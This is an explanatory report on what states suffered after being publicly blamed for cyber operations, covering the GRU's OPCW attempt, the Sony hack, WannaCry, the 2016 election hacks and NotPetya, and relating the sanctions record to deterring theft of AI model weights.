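# Consequences states suffered after publicly attributed cyber operations

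## What can a government do to a state it blames for a hack?

A cyber operation is unauthorised access to computer systems by or for a state, in order to spy, steal, disrupt or destroy. Governments don't disclose many of the operations they discover. A government makes a public attribution when it openly states that a named state, agency or person was responsible for an operation. It may then impose sanctions, bring criminal charges against the hackers or expel diplomats. Since the mid-2010s the United States and its allies have used all of these penalties, mostly against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

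The consequences for accused states are relevant to a newer problem, the theft of model weights from the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A state that steals them risks being discovered and publicly accused by the victim's government. Whether that risk would deter a state depends on how much harm an accusation does to it, and past accusations are the obvious evidence.

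### From a parked car to a press conference

On 10 April 2018 four men from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. The next day they hired a car and began to scout the headquarters in The Hague of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the international ban on such weapons. The GRU had already tried and failed to hack the OPCW remotely. It was interested because OPCW scientists were testing samples from Salisbury, the English city where someone had poisoned the former GRU officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter. British intelligence warned the Dutch that Russians might be about to try a hack from close range. On 13 April Dutch counter-intelligence officers stopped the four men beside the building, who had a Wi-Fi antenna, a computer and specialist hacking equipment. Egloff and Smeets reconstruct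 the case in detail in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*.

Usually, a company or an agency finds unfamiliar software or odd traffic in its network, and investigators work backwards. In technical attribution, they compare the intruders' tools, servers and habits with those of earlier operations until they can tie the intrusion to a known group. Intelligence attribution uses intercepted messages, human sources or access to the hackers' own machines to connect that group to an organisation and its orders. This second step is often harder. Egloff and Smeets distinguish knowing who sat at the keyboard from knowing who is responsible, and they borrow a scale with ten degrees of state responsibility for an intrusion. The looser a government's control over the hackers, the more easily it can deny involvement. In The Hague, the Dutch could skip most of this work because they had the men, the equipment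 and a receipt for a taxi ride from the GRU barracks to the airport in Moscow.

Even so, the Dutch government said nothing in public for 174 days. It spent part of that time deciding whether and how to speak, and part working with the British and Americans to win other states' support. On 4 October 2018 the Dutch defence ministry held a press conference and showed copies of passports and photographs of the equipment. The same day, American prosecutors announced charges against seven GRU officers, including the four from the car. Within the next day, seventeen other states and two international organisations had backed the accusation in some form. Russia rejected it.

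### Reasons to stay silent

The Dutch could hold a press conference because an arrest in a car park reveals very little about how an intelligence service works. Egloff and Smeets argue that a similar display would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan through access to the GRU's computers. Governments most often stay silent to avoid exposing such sources. An accusation without evidence persuades few people, but the accused state can learn from published evidence where it was careless. Hackers who know they are being watched change their methods or abandon the operation, and the victim's intelligence service, or an ally's, may lose access that took years to gain.

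A government may also hold back for political reasons. It may be negotiating with the other state over something more important to it, or it may fear retaliation in kind. If it hopes to put somebody on trial, a public accusation by ministers can prejudice the case. It may also carry out similar operations itself. Egloff and Smeets point out that the US National Security Agency is known to have gained deep access to United Nations networks, which makes it awkward for the United States and its partners to condemn other states for hacking international organisations.

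If a government stays silent about hacks for years, however, other states can read that as acceptance. It also cannot count on keeping a hack secret, since security companies and university researchers track many of the same hackers and publish when it suits them. A middle course is to complain privately, which leaves public blame as the next step.

### Statements, charges and expulsions

The mildest public response is a joint statement, in which several governments condemn an operation together. By itself, it damages only the accused state's reputation. This matters more to a state that presents itself as law-abiding than to one that likes to be seen flouting the rules, which may even enjoy the exposure. A stronger argument for joint statements is that governments that have agreed on who was responsible have removed one obstacle to acting together.

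An indictment is a formal criminal charge, in these cases usually against officers or contractors whom the charging state cannot arrest. Maurer and Hinck (2019) explain in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* that American prosecutors must show a grand jury or a judge probable cause, so they need evidence they can use in court, whereas a public statement can rest on secret intelligence. Prosecutors must also name individuals, who then risk arrest in any of the more than 100 countries that have extradition treaties with the United States.

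Maurer and Hinck counted 24 American cases between 2013 and May 2019 against 93 foreign nationals for state-linked hacking and online influence operations. Few of the accused were arrested. Canadian authorities arrested one of them, Karim Baratov, for his part in a 2014 hack of Yahoo. An indictment can hurt someone like Baratov, who helped an intelligence service from outside and lived where he could be arrested. It does much less harm to a serving officer in Moscow who never planned to travel to the West. Charges also risk a response in kind. After Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, China detained the Canadian citizen Michael Kovrig, which many observers saw as retaliation.

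A government can also expel intelligence officers whom the accused state has posted to its country under diplomatic cover. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a host government send a diplomat home without giving a reason, and because diplomats are immune from prosecution, it often has no stronger measure available against them. Expulsion disrupts the accused state's spying only in that country, and only until it can rebuild its station there. It doesn't affect hackers who work from their home country. The accused state often expels diplomats in return.

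### The American and European sanctions lists

A designation places a person or an organisation on a sanctions list. President Barack Obama created the main American sanctions list for hacking on 1 April 2015 with Executive Order 13694, *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015). The Treasury Secretary chooses the targets after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. American banks and companies, including their foreign branches, must then freeze any of the target's property they hold and may not deal with the target. The target also loses the right to enter the United States. The Treasury gives no warning, because the target could move the money first.

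How much US sanctions hurt a target depends on whether it has money, customers or travel plans within US reach. Banks extend that reach. Peters explains in *Unpacking US Cyber Sanctions* that banks are liable for holding accounts for illicit actors even if they break the rules unintentionally, so they often turn away anyone who looks risky.

The 2015 grounds for designation were fairly narrow. They covered attacks on the computers or services of critical infrastructure, significant disruption of a computer or network, and significant theft of money, trade secrets or personal data "for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain". The harm also had to pose a significant threat to American security, foreign policy or the economy. The grounds did not cover hacking a ministry only to read its cables. In December 2016, Obama added election interference.

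President Joe Biden rewrote the list of grounds for sanctions in January 2025 with an order titled *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025). The order made gaining or attempting unauthorised access to an American or allied computer a ground in its own right, so long as the threat is significant, and the Treasury need not show a commercial motive. It also replaced "trade secrets" with the wider category of intellectual property and confidential business information. A military laboratory that stole model weights for its own use could previously have argued that it sought no commercial advantage, but that argument would not help it under the present wording. President Donald Trump's amendment of June 2025 limited the sanctions to ["any foreign person"](), which makes no difference to a foreign intelligence service.

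 That amendment, which Broadband Breakfast reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order on Cyber Security* (2025), left the rest of the machinery in place.

The American government has used its cyber sanctions authority sparingly. Peters counted a little over 300 people and organisations under American sanctions for malicious cyber activity by December 2020, out of nearly 8,000 sanctions of all kinds. Most had ties to Iran, Russia or North Korea, and prosecutors had also charged about half of them. The Treasury can also use other authorities, including Executive Order 14024, an April 2021 order on Russia that it first used in the response to the SolarWinds intrusion.

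The operation against the OPCW led the European Union to create its own sanctions regime for cyber-attacks. European leaders called for one in October 2018, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The member governments adopted it on 17 May 2019 in what is now the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2025). The regime covers attacks with a significant effect that come from outside the Union and threaten it or its members. The penalties are again an asset freeze and a travel ban.

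The Council can add a name only by unanimity, so any one of the 27 governments can block a listing, whether out of friendship with the accused state or to extract a concession on another issue. The first listings, in July 2020, covered six people and three organisations from Russia, China and North Korea. Four of the six people were the officers from The Hague, listed 27 months after their arrest. Under the decision's preamble, a listing does not legally attribute an operation to a state, which remains a separate political choice for each member government.

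### The trade-secrets act

The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) gave the United States a second tool in January 2023. It requires the President to report to Congress every year on foreign persons who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft need not involve hacking, and "knowingly" also covers people who should have known. The President must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on each company or other entity in the report, and both an asset freeze and a visa ban on each individual.

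The President must impose penalties under the act only once he himself has identified a culprit, and he can waive them in the national interest if he tells Congress why within 15 days. The penalties also vary widely in severity. They include a full asset freeze and a block on bank transfers, but a President could reach the required five with a ban on government purchases from the company, a refusal of export credit, American votes against loans from international lenders, a cap on American bank loans and a visa ban for its executives. Those would hardly affect a Chinese company that sells and borrows at home. The act does not authorize sanctions on imported goods, and the whole section expires in January 2030.

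The new act went unused for three years, until the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools, along with its owner and a related company in the United Arab Emirates, on 24 February 2026 (Steptoe, *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-Of-Its-Kind Sanctions*). Operation Zero had allegedly bought tools that an executive of an American defence contractor stole from his employer. The Treasury listed the same three targets under the 2015 order that day, so the new act's sanctions added to an asset freeze that the order already provided. The act was used a second time on 19 October 2026, against five Chinese entities over Google's AI trade secrets (Steptoe, *Sanctions Update*, 2026).

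### Export controls, tariffs and hacking back

A government can do a company great harm by cutting off its supplies, even if the company has no dollars to freeze. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence, often refused, to receive American-controlled technology. In 2018 the department barred the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua from receiving American chip components, in the same week that prosecutors charged it over stolen chip designs. Maurer and Hinck cite the case as an example of charges and export controls working together. Such restrictions are effective against a manufacturer that depends on American parts, but have almost no effect on a military unit that buys ordinary laptops through a shop.

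Trade measures affect even more people and businesses. When Obama signed the 2015 order, he listed "trade policy tools" among the means he intended to use, alongside diplomacy and law enforcement. A tariff hurts exporters who had nothing to do with the hack, and through them it may put pressure on a government that would ignore sanctions on a few officers. The accusing country's own importers also pay the tariff, which is one reason governments rarely raise tariffs over a single intrusion.

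A government can also retaliate covertly by having its security services break into or disable the accused state's systems. This may well be the most damaging response available, but governments rarely announce it, so a count of penalties based on public documents will miss nearly all of it.

### What international law allows

Most of these measures are retorsion, meaning conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation. A state may expel a diplomat, refuse a visa or stop selling chips without first proving that anybody broke international law. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but is allowed in response to another state's wrong. The original act must breach international law and still be going on, and the victim must be able to attribute it to the other state by legal standards. The response must be proportionate, reversible and generally announced beforehand.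 The notice requirement makes secret hacking hard to justify as a countermeasure. Tariffs that break a trade agreement would need to qualify as a countermeasure or fall under an exception in the agreement itself.

The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom have designed their cyber sanctions as retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, in large part because of how international law treats espionage. Every country punishes spying under its own criminal law, but Egloff and Smeets observe that international law largely does not address whether states may spy on each other in peacetime. No treaty contains a general ban. A ban could not easily arise from customary law either, because customary law grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and states spy constantly. Narrower rules may still prohibit a particular operation. France holds that a cyber attack on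 systems in its territory violates its sovereignty, while the United Kingdom regards sovereignty as a principle from which no such specific prohibition follows. The rule against intervening in another state's affairs applies only where there is coercion, and copying a file does not involve any.

Governments sort operations by purpose. Spying collects information for the state's own use, and victims tend to complain and fix their security. Commercial theft takes a company's secrets to benefit its competitors. The United States considers this unacceptable, and it was the most common allegation in the cases that Maurer and Hinck collected. Destructive operations wipe data or disable machines, and in an extreme case could amount to a use of force, although most publicly known operations fall well short of that. The categories overlap, because an intruder who can read a system can often damage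 it too. The theft of model weights doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The weights are a company's property, but a state might want them for its army or intelligence services, and could then call the theft ordinary spying.

### Deterrence and the added penalty

All the measures so far rely mainly on deterrence by punishment, in which a government discourages an act by threatening consequences afterwards. Deterrence by denial makes the act less likely to succeed, or less useful if it does. For model weights, that would mean better security around the servers, or a model that loses its value before the thief can use it. Public attribution can also serve denial. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, said her agency had named the GRU as exploiting one software flaw because doing so led owners of vulnerable networks to fix it sooner.

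Punishing a state for a hack can deter it only to the extent that the punishment adds to what the state would have suffered anyway. North Korea was under heavy sanctions for its nuclear weapons long before most of its hacks came to light. If the Treasury sanctions one more North Korean officer, the added penalty is close to zero, because he has no American bank account and no prospect of a visa, and American companies are already barred from trading with his employer. Peters cites a consistent finding from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that sanctions changed behaviour when the target already depended on the United States or had some relationship with it. Sanctions can still add to the penalty if they target the foreign banks and traders who handle North Korea's money, since these have something to lose.

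Counting every penalty announced after a hack can overstate its consequences, because governments often punish several offences at once. The American charges of October 2018 covered operations against the OPCW, anti-doping agencies, the nuclear company Westinghouse and a Swiss laboratory, and they came amid a wider confrontation with Russia over the Salisbury poisoning. Nobody can say how much of that response was due to the OPCW operation alone.

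## What did North Korea pay for the Sony Pictures hack?

In late November 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures Entertainment, Sony's Hollywood studio. The studio took its entire network offline. The hackers had also copied staff records, business files and tens of thousands of confidential emails, which they began to publish. On 8 December they demanded that Sony cancel *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits two journalists to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. They later threatened attacks like those of 11 September 2001 if cinemas showed it. The major American chains refused to show the film and Sony halted its release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

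Sony's direct costs were small for a company of its size. Sony's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2015* (2015) put them at about $41 million, mostly for investigation and repairs, in a year when the film division earned an operating profit of $488 million. A company executive said in the Los Angeles Times' *Sony trims full-year loss forecast to $1.4 billion* (2015) that Sony expected its insurers to repay a significant portion. These costs exclude the harm to employees whose personal records the hackers stole.

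### Accusation within a month

On 19 December, less than four weeks after Sony confirmed the attack, the FBI publicly blamed the North Korean government. Sony had reported the intrusion within hours, which the FBI said helped its investigators. By comparison, the Dutch took 174 days to accuse Russia over four men they had caught in person.

The FBI's *Update in Sony Investigation* gave three technical grounds for blaming North Korea. The program that wiped Sony's machines shared lines of code, encryption methods and deletion methods with earlier malware that the FBI attributed to North Korea. It also contained internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools resembled those from a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI said it was holding back further evidence to protect its sources.

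President Obama promised the same day that the United States would "respond proportionally", at a time and in a manner of its choosing. He also criticised Sony for withdrawing the film, which the studio then released online and in a small number of cinemas. Obama later called the hack "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war, which lowered expectations of what a proportional response would be.

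### Ten hours offline

North Korea's four main internet connections began to fail within hours of Obama's accusation, and on 22 December they went down completely for nearly ten hours. The network was already fragile because all four ran through one Chinese state-owned provider. James Cowie, a researcher who studied the outage, thought it looked like an attack, but *US did not 'hack back' against North Korea* (Bridis and Lederman, 2015) quotes him as saying that "it could have been anybody".

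North Korea's National Defence Commission blamed the United States for the country's internet outage and called Obama a monkey. A State Department spokeswoman encouraged the suspicion, perhaps by accident, when she said that some American responses would be visible and others might not be. The next day she denied hinting at anything. In January two unnamed American officials told Bridis and Lederman that the outage was not a US operation.

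In March 2015, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, called North Korea's internet outage retaliation for the Sony hack but would not say which agency was responsible, according to UPI's *North Korea Internet outage was payback for Sony hack, U.S. official says* (2015). A week later Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, relayed a Daily Beast report that the United States had carried out limited cyber operations against North Korea before the outage but had not caused it. Independent hackers had claimed responsibility. Former intelligence officials added that the United States would hesitate to shut down the whole network because it was using it to spy on North Korea's nuclear programme.

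That last point is a good reason to doubt McCaul's version, though not a conclusive one. In *North Korea DDoSed Off the Internet*, the security specialist Schneier (2014) observed that outsiders could not tell whether a government or a couple of hackers was responsible, either for the outage or for the attack on Sony. Even if the United States caused the outage, North Korea suffered very little from it, since few of its people can use the internet.

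### Sanctions on arms dealers

On 2 January 2015 Obama signed *Executive Order 13687* (2015), and the Treasury immediately used it to sanction three organisations and ten officials. This was the first time the United States had sanctioned another country in direct retaliation for a cyber attack on an American company.

One of the three organisations was the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), the military intelligence service that runs many of North Korea's hacking operations. The other two were the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, the country's main arms dealer, and Korea Tangun Trading Corporation, which buys technology for defence research. Nearly all of the ten officials worked for these two companies, in places such as Iran, Syria and Namibia. American officials acknowledged they could not connect any of the ten to the hack.

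The Treasury could list them anyway because the order covered any official of the North Korean government or ruling party, and any organisation that either controlled. Daniel Glaser, then an assistant secretary at the Treasury, told Congress that his department had never had this power before (*Testimony of Assistant Secretary Daniel L. Glaser*). The White House presented the sanctions as its answer to the Sony hack, but alongside the "destructive, coercive cyber-related actions" of November and December 2014, the order also cited breaches of United Nations resolutions on nuclear weapons and serious human rights abuses.

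The usual asset freeze and entry ban could hardly have hurt the three organisations, which were already on the American sanctions list. Officials could not say whether any of the ten individuals had American assets to freeze, according to the Associated Press's *US says North Korea sanctions step 1 in Sony response* (2015). Sanger and Schmidt (2015), in *More Sanctions on North Korea After Sony Case*, called the measures "largely symbolic". Samuel Cutler, a policy adviser at a law firm that specialises in sanctions, similarly described them as signalling in Sanction Law's *Treasury Rings in the New Year with DPRK Sanctions*.

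If the sanctions hurt North Korea, they probably did so through the ten officials. An arms salesman in Namibia needs a bank account, and a cautious local bank may close it once the Treasury names him. Analysts told the Washington Post at the time that the sanctions might cause "some new financial pain" (article archived by News Sniffer). Any such harm fell on North Korea's weapons exports rather than on its hackers.

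Obama also considered returning North Korea to the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, but he left office without doing so. North Korea denied responsibility for the hack but praised it as a "righteous deed". It proposed a joint investigation, which Washington ignored, according to DW's *Pyongyang slams US over new sanctions*.

### Doubts about the culprit

Several security companies did not believe the FBI, arguing that American intelligence agencies had been too ready to blame an old enemy and that skilled hackers could have planted a false trail. One of them, Norse, suspected that disgruntled Sony employees had worked in stages since July and that North Korea had only applauded the hack once it became public. The blog Rogers Park Bench (2014) collected Norse's statements to the press. The sceptics had a fair point about the published evidence, since one group of hackers can reuse another's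 code and servers. The government replied, correctly, that outside experts had not seen the classified material, but this left them with no way to check its claim.

The public evidence became much stronger in September 2018, when American prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. According to the Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, investigators had traced email and social media accounts, aliases and shared code that connected the Sony hack to later operations. Some of the aliases and accounts from the Sony attack were used again in 2016 and 2017 to send deceptive emails to American defence contractors, and whoever used them sometimes connected from North Korean IP addresses.

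The complaint also makes it hard to believe that a resentful insider was responsible. It alleges that, around the time of the Sony attack, the same group tried to hack a cinema chain and a British company that was producing a drama about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea. A former Sony employee would have had no obvious reason to do either. No court has tested these allegations, because Park has never stood trial, but they are far more detailed than what the FBI released in 2014. The complaint came almost four years after the FBI accused North Korea, but the early weakness of the public case did little to spare the country. The United States had imposed sanctions within two weeks of the FBI's announcement, when doubts were greatest.

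### WannaCry and the charges against Park

North Korea's hackers kept attacking after January 2015. According to the Justice Department, Park's group, which security companies call Lazarus, broke into the central bank of Bangladesh and in February 2016 sent fraudulent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders moved $81 million to accounts elsewhere in Asia. Between 2015 and 2018 the group tried to steal at least $1 billion from banks in this way.

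In May 2017, the North Korean group behind the Sony hack released WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked a computer's files for ransom. It infected hundreds of thousands of machines in more than 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, estimated that the group's malware had caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, and possibly billions.

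The White House publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, seven months after the attack. Prosecutors filed the complaint against Park under seal on 8 June 2018, four days before President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore. They unsealed it on 6 September, and the Treasury sanctioned Park and his employer, Chosun Expo, the same day. These were the first American penalties for North Korean hacking since the Sony sanctions 44 months earlier, according to *U.S. Presses Criminal Charges and Sanctions against North Korean Cyber Operative* (2018), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The robbery in Bangladesh and the WannaCry attack both took place during those 44 months.

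Park faces up to 25 years in prison if convicted, but American officials believe he is in North Korea. In 2019 the Treasury imposed sanctions on the Lazarus Group and two of its offshoots. The European Union's first cyber sanctions, in July 2020, covered one North Korean organisation, Chosun Expo. They came more than three years after WannaCry and more than five after the Sony hack.

In February 2021 American prosecutors replaced the case against Park with a wider indictment that added two programmers, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il. The indictment described all three as members of RGB units, according to the Secret Service (2021). The charges covered attempts to steal or extort up to $1.3 billion, according to JURIST's *North Koreans charged in series of cyberattacks against US* (2021). That sum gives some idea of what the hackers thought they could gain while under American sanctions.

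### How much did the penalties add?

The later designations could add even less than those of 2015. By March 2018, American law froze all property of the North Korean government and ruling party and barred Americans from most dealings with them. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, set out these rules in *Reissuance of North Korea Sanctions Regulations* (2018). Chosun Expo was a front for the government, so the freeze applied to it before the Treasury named it.

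Publishing Chosun Expo's name may still have done the company some harm. It had an office in China, and its programmers did ordinary paid work for clients around the world who may not have known whom they were hiring. Some of those clients, and their banks, presumably stopped dealing with the company once it was on a public list. It had the most to lose from exposure of all the targets in these two cases. Its income isn't public, so nobody outside North Korea can say how much it lost.

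The Sony hack probably cost North Korea close to nothing in assets or trade with the United States, plus some unknown and probably small loss to its arms salesmen. The response to WannaCry added criminal charges against men who are unlikely to travel to a country that would arrest them, and cost one front company some business. Nothing in the public evidence suggests that all these penalties together cost North Korea more than the $81 million it stole from Bangladesh Bank, so that one theft probably more than covered them. The stolen money also passed through the New York Fed, at the centre of the financial system from which the sanctions were supposed to exclude North Korea.

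The United States still had penalties it could impose on North Korea in 2015. Klingner (2015), in *Tumultuous Year Ahead for Korean Peninsula*, pointed out that Washington had enforced its laws more firmly against Iran, Syria, Burma and Zimbabwe than against North Korea. He thought the Treasury could do much more through its hold over dollar payments, because even an isolated government has to pay foreign suppliers. On this view, North Korea suffered little for the Sony hack partly because the United States chose not to punish it more severely.

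### Pressure on foreign banks

The best evidence for Klingner's argument is an earlier case, in which the Treasury sanctioned North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank for supporting the country's weapons trade. Glaser testified that Japan and Australia then did the same, and that several important banks in the region, including Chinese ones, cut their ties with the Foreign Trade Bank. North Korea depended much more on its neighbours than on the United States, so losing those banks did it real harm.

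But North Korea suffered that harm before the Sony hack, and because of its weapons programmes, so it cannot count as an added penalty for the hack. Executive Order 13687 allowed the Treasury to sanction foreigners who gave North Korea financial support. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for sanctions on Asian banks as soon as Obama signed it, but all thirteen names on the first list were North Korean.

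This kind of pressure also becomes harder to repeat. Glaser conceded that North Korea's growing isolation had made it a more complex target. Banks that have already cut ties with it can't be pressured to do so again, and the remaining intermediaries tend to be smaller and better hidden. The Treasury has since targeted them more directly. Its *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds* describes a later round of sanctions against eight people and two organisations for laundering money from cybercrime and from North Koreans who work remotely for foreign companies under false identities. Such sanctions can cost North Korea money if launderers charge more for the risk or if frozen funds never reach Pyongyang.

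Sanctions have not stopped the income. The fake IT workers alone earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. North Korean hackers have also since stolen large sums in cryptocurrency, which they can move without a bank's consent. In October 2026, the Treasury was still adding Russians and North Koreans to its sanctions list for laundering the workers' pay (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

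## What did Russia pay for NotPetya and SolarWinds?

Russia had much more to lose from Western penalties than North Korea did. In 2016 its government sold bonds to foreign investors, its arms makers exported to dozens of countries, and its diplomats worked in large embassies across the West. Its intelligence services then carried out two of the largest cyber operations on record. In June 2017 military hackers released NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data in more than 60 countries. In 2020 Russian spies entered the networks of nine American federal agencies and about 100 companies by tampering with software from SolarWinds, a Texas company.

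Before either operation, the United States had already sanctioned Russia for hacking during the 2016 presidential election. Penalties for NotPetya and SolarWinds therefore count as additional only where they went beyond those sanctions.

### The 2016 election hacks

In 2015 and 2016 Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee, the Democratic Party's governing body, and the GRU had stolen emails published online before the 2016 election. The party discovered the intrusion in the spring of 2016. The Obama administration publicly blamed Russia about five months later, on 7 October, and announced penalties on 29 December. Obama said in *Statement on United States Actions in Response to Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016) that the penalties followed repeated private and public warnings. The Associated Press called them his administration's strongest response yet to a cyber attack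 in *Obama retaliates against Russia for election hacking* (FOX 4, 2016).

Obama sanctioned the GRU and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, along with four GRU commanders and three organisations that had helped the GRU. He also expelled 35 Russian officials and closed two Russian government compounds, in Maryland and New York. The expulsions and closures did the most practical damage, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) presented them as a response to two years of Russian police and security officers harassing American diplomats, not as punishment for the hack. In another announcement the same day, the White House (2016) called the 35 "intelligence operatives" and said some further measures would stay secret.

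American agencies also published technical details of the hackers' malware, so that network owners could block it and the Russians would have to rebuild their tools. Nobody outside the Russian services knows how much work this caused, but it may well have inconvenienced the hackers more than an asset freeze did.

Congress did not trust President Trump to keep the sanctions in place. In the summer of 2017 it passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) with only five votes against across both chambers, and Trump reluctantly signed it on 2 August. The act wrote Obama's cyber sanctions into law and gave Congress a chance to block a president from lifting them. It also required the President to sanction anyone who undermined cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government.

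Another part of CAATSA threatened Russia's income by putting foreigners who did significant business with Russian arms makers at risk of American sanctions. The United States used this power in 2018 against a Chinese military procurement agency that had bought Russian fighter jets and missiles, and in 2020 against its Turkish equivalent. Russia earned billions of dollars a year from arms exports, so losing customers could have cost it far more than anything Obama did. But Congress passed the act over Ukraine and Syria as well as the election, and arms sales also depend on many other things, so it is hard to say how much of any loss was due to the hacks.

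President Vladimir Putin had declined to expel anyone in December 2016, apparently hoping for better relations under Trump. After Congress passed CAATSA, he ordered the United States to cut its staff in Russia by 755 people, to 455. Most of the 755 were local Russian employees of the embassy and consulates. In response, the United States closed the Russian consulate in San Francisco. The United States lost many more staff in this exchange than Russia did.

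In July 2018 Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, charged twelve GRU officers over the election hacks. His indictment gave the street address where the officers worked, as the podcast Darknet Diaries noted. None of the twelve has stood trial.

### How much damage did NotPetya do?

NotPetya began with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. GRU hackers broke into its maker and sent malware to customers. On 27 June 2017 computers across Ukraine displayed a demand for a $300 ransom, but the hackers had not kept the keys to unlock the files, because they wanted to destroy data. The malware spread between machines partly by using a hacking tool stolen from the National Security Agency and leaked. It then spread through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company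 Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers, and it recovered the core of its network only because a power cut had taken one server in Ghana offline before the attack.

Most accounts put the worldwide damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. The number comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg in 2018. The government has not published the calculation behind it.

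Tom Johansmeyer, who researches cyber insurance, estimated the total losses at $4.9 billion in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. He added up insurance data, company reports and an estimate for Ukraine. He assumed that companies which published no figure had lost little, since large listed companies usually have to disclose serious losses. The assumption is reasonable for listed companies but less so for private ones.

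The estimate for Ukraine, up to $560 million, is especially weak. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traced it to the country's finance minister, who had offered 0.5% of GDP as his "boldest assumption". Johansmeyer thinks the true figure could be as low as $200 million.

Estimates of individual companies' losses also differ. *Does Your Cyber Insurance Cover a State-Sponsored Attack?* (Bateman 2020) put the drug maker Merck's loss at $1.3 billion. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used $670 million, Merck's reported cost for 2017 alone. The study identified eight listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly, with reported losses totaling about $1.8 billion.

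They then compared how profits changed after the attack at these companies' customers and at similar firms that did not buy from the victims. By what they call a conservative estimate, the customers lost another $7.3 billion, with the worst losses at firms that had few other suppliers. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported that an earlier version of the study put this loss at $15 billion, so the result depends heavily on method. The direct and indirect losses together come close to the White House's $10 billion figure, but probably by coincidence, since there is no sign that the White House counted the customers' lost profits.

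NotPetya probably caused at least $4 billion to $5 billion of damage that researchers can trace, and perhaps twice that. Some of the damage was in Russia, where the victims included the oil company Rosneft and the state bank Sberbank. Johansmeyer estimates the total Russian loss at about $245 million. He took the share of revenue that Maersk and Merck lost, applied it to the two Russian companies, and cut the result by 80% because their main operations had kept running. He then scaled it up to cover smaller victims. He admits the 80% cut is arbitrary, so the figure is little better than a guess. Still, it may be larger than any loss that can be tied to foreign penalties for NotPetya alone.

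### Blame after 233 days

Within days of the attack, the Slovak security company ESET connected NotPetya to Sandworm, a hacking group that had twice cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. Western governments said nothing official for months. Britain blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack, and the United States followed within hours, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Canada, Australia and New Zealand supported them.

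The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and promised "international consequences". When reporters asked what these would be, a national security official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018)). The accusation also caused problems for some victims. Merck's insurers argued that a Russian military attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded, and Merck spent years in court before it won.

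Four weeks later, on 15 March, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* announced sanctions against five organisations and 19 people. Three of the organisations and 13 of the people were sanctioned because of the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that had posed as American voters on social media. The rest were the FSB, the GRU and six GRU officials. Of the individual entries, only the one for the GRU mentioned NotPetya.

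The GRU and four of the six officials had been on the sanctions list since December 2016. The other two, Sergei Afanasyev and Grigoriy Molchanov, were new, but the Treasury listed them for acting on the GRU's behalf and did not accuse either man of any part in NotPetya. The United States therefore responded to an attack that cost billions of dollars by extending its sanctions to two more Russian officials.

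The Treasury introduced its announcement by listing NotPetya among the acts it was responding to, along with election interference and intrusions into American power and water systems. It also mentioned Crimea, corruption and the Salisbury poisoning. The emptywheel blog post *The New Russian Hack Sanctions* (2018) remarked on how many different acts the government claimed to be punishing at once.

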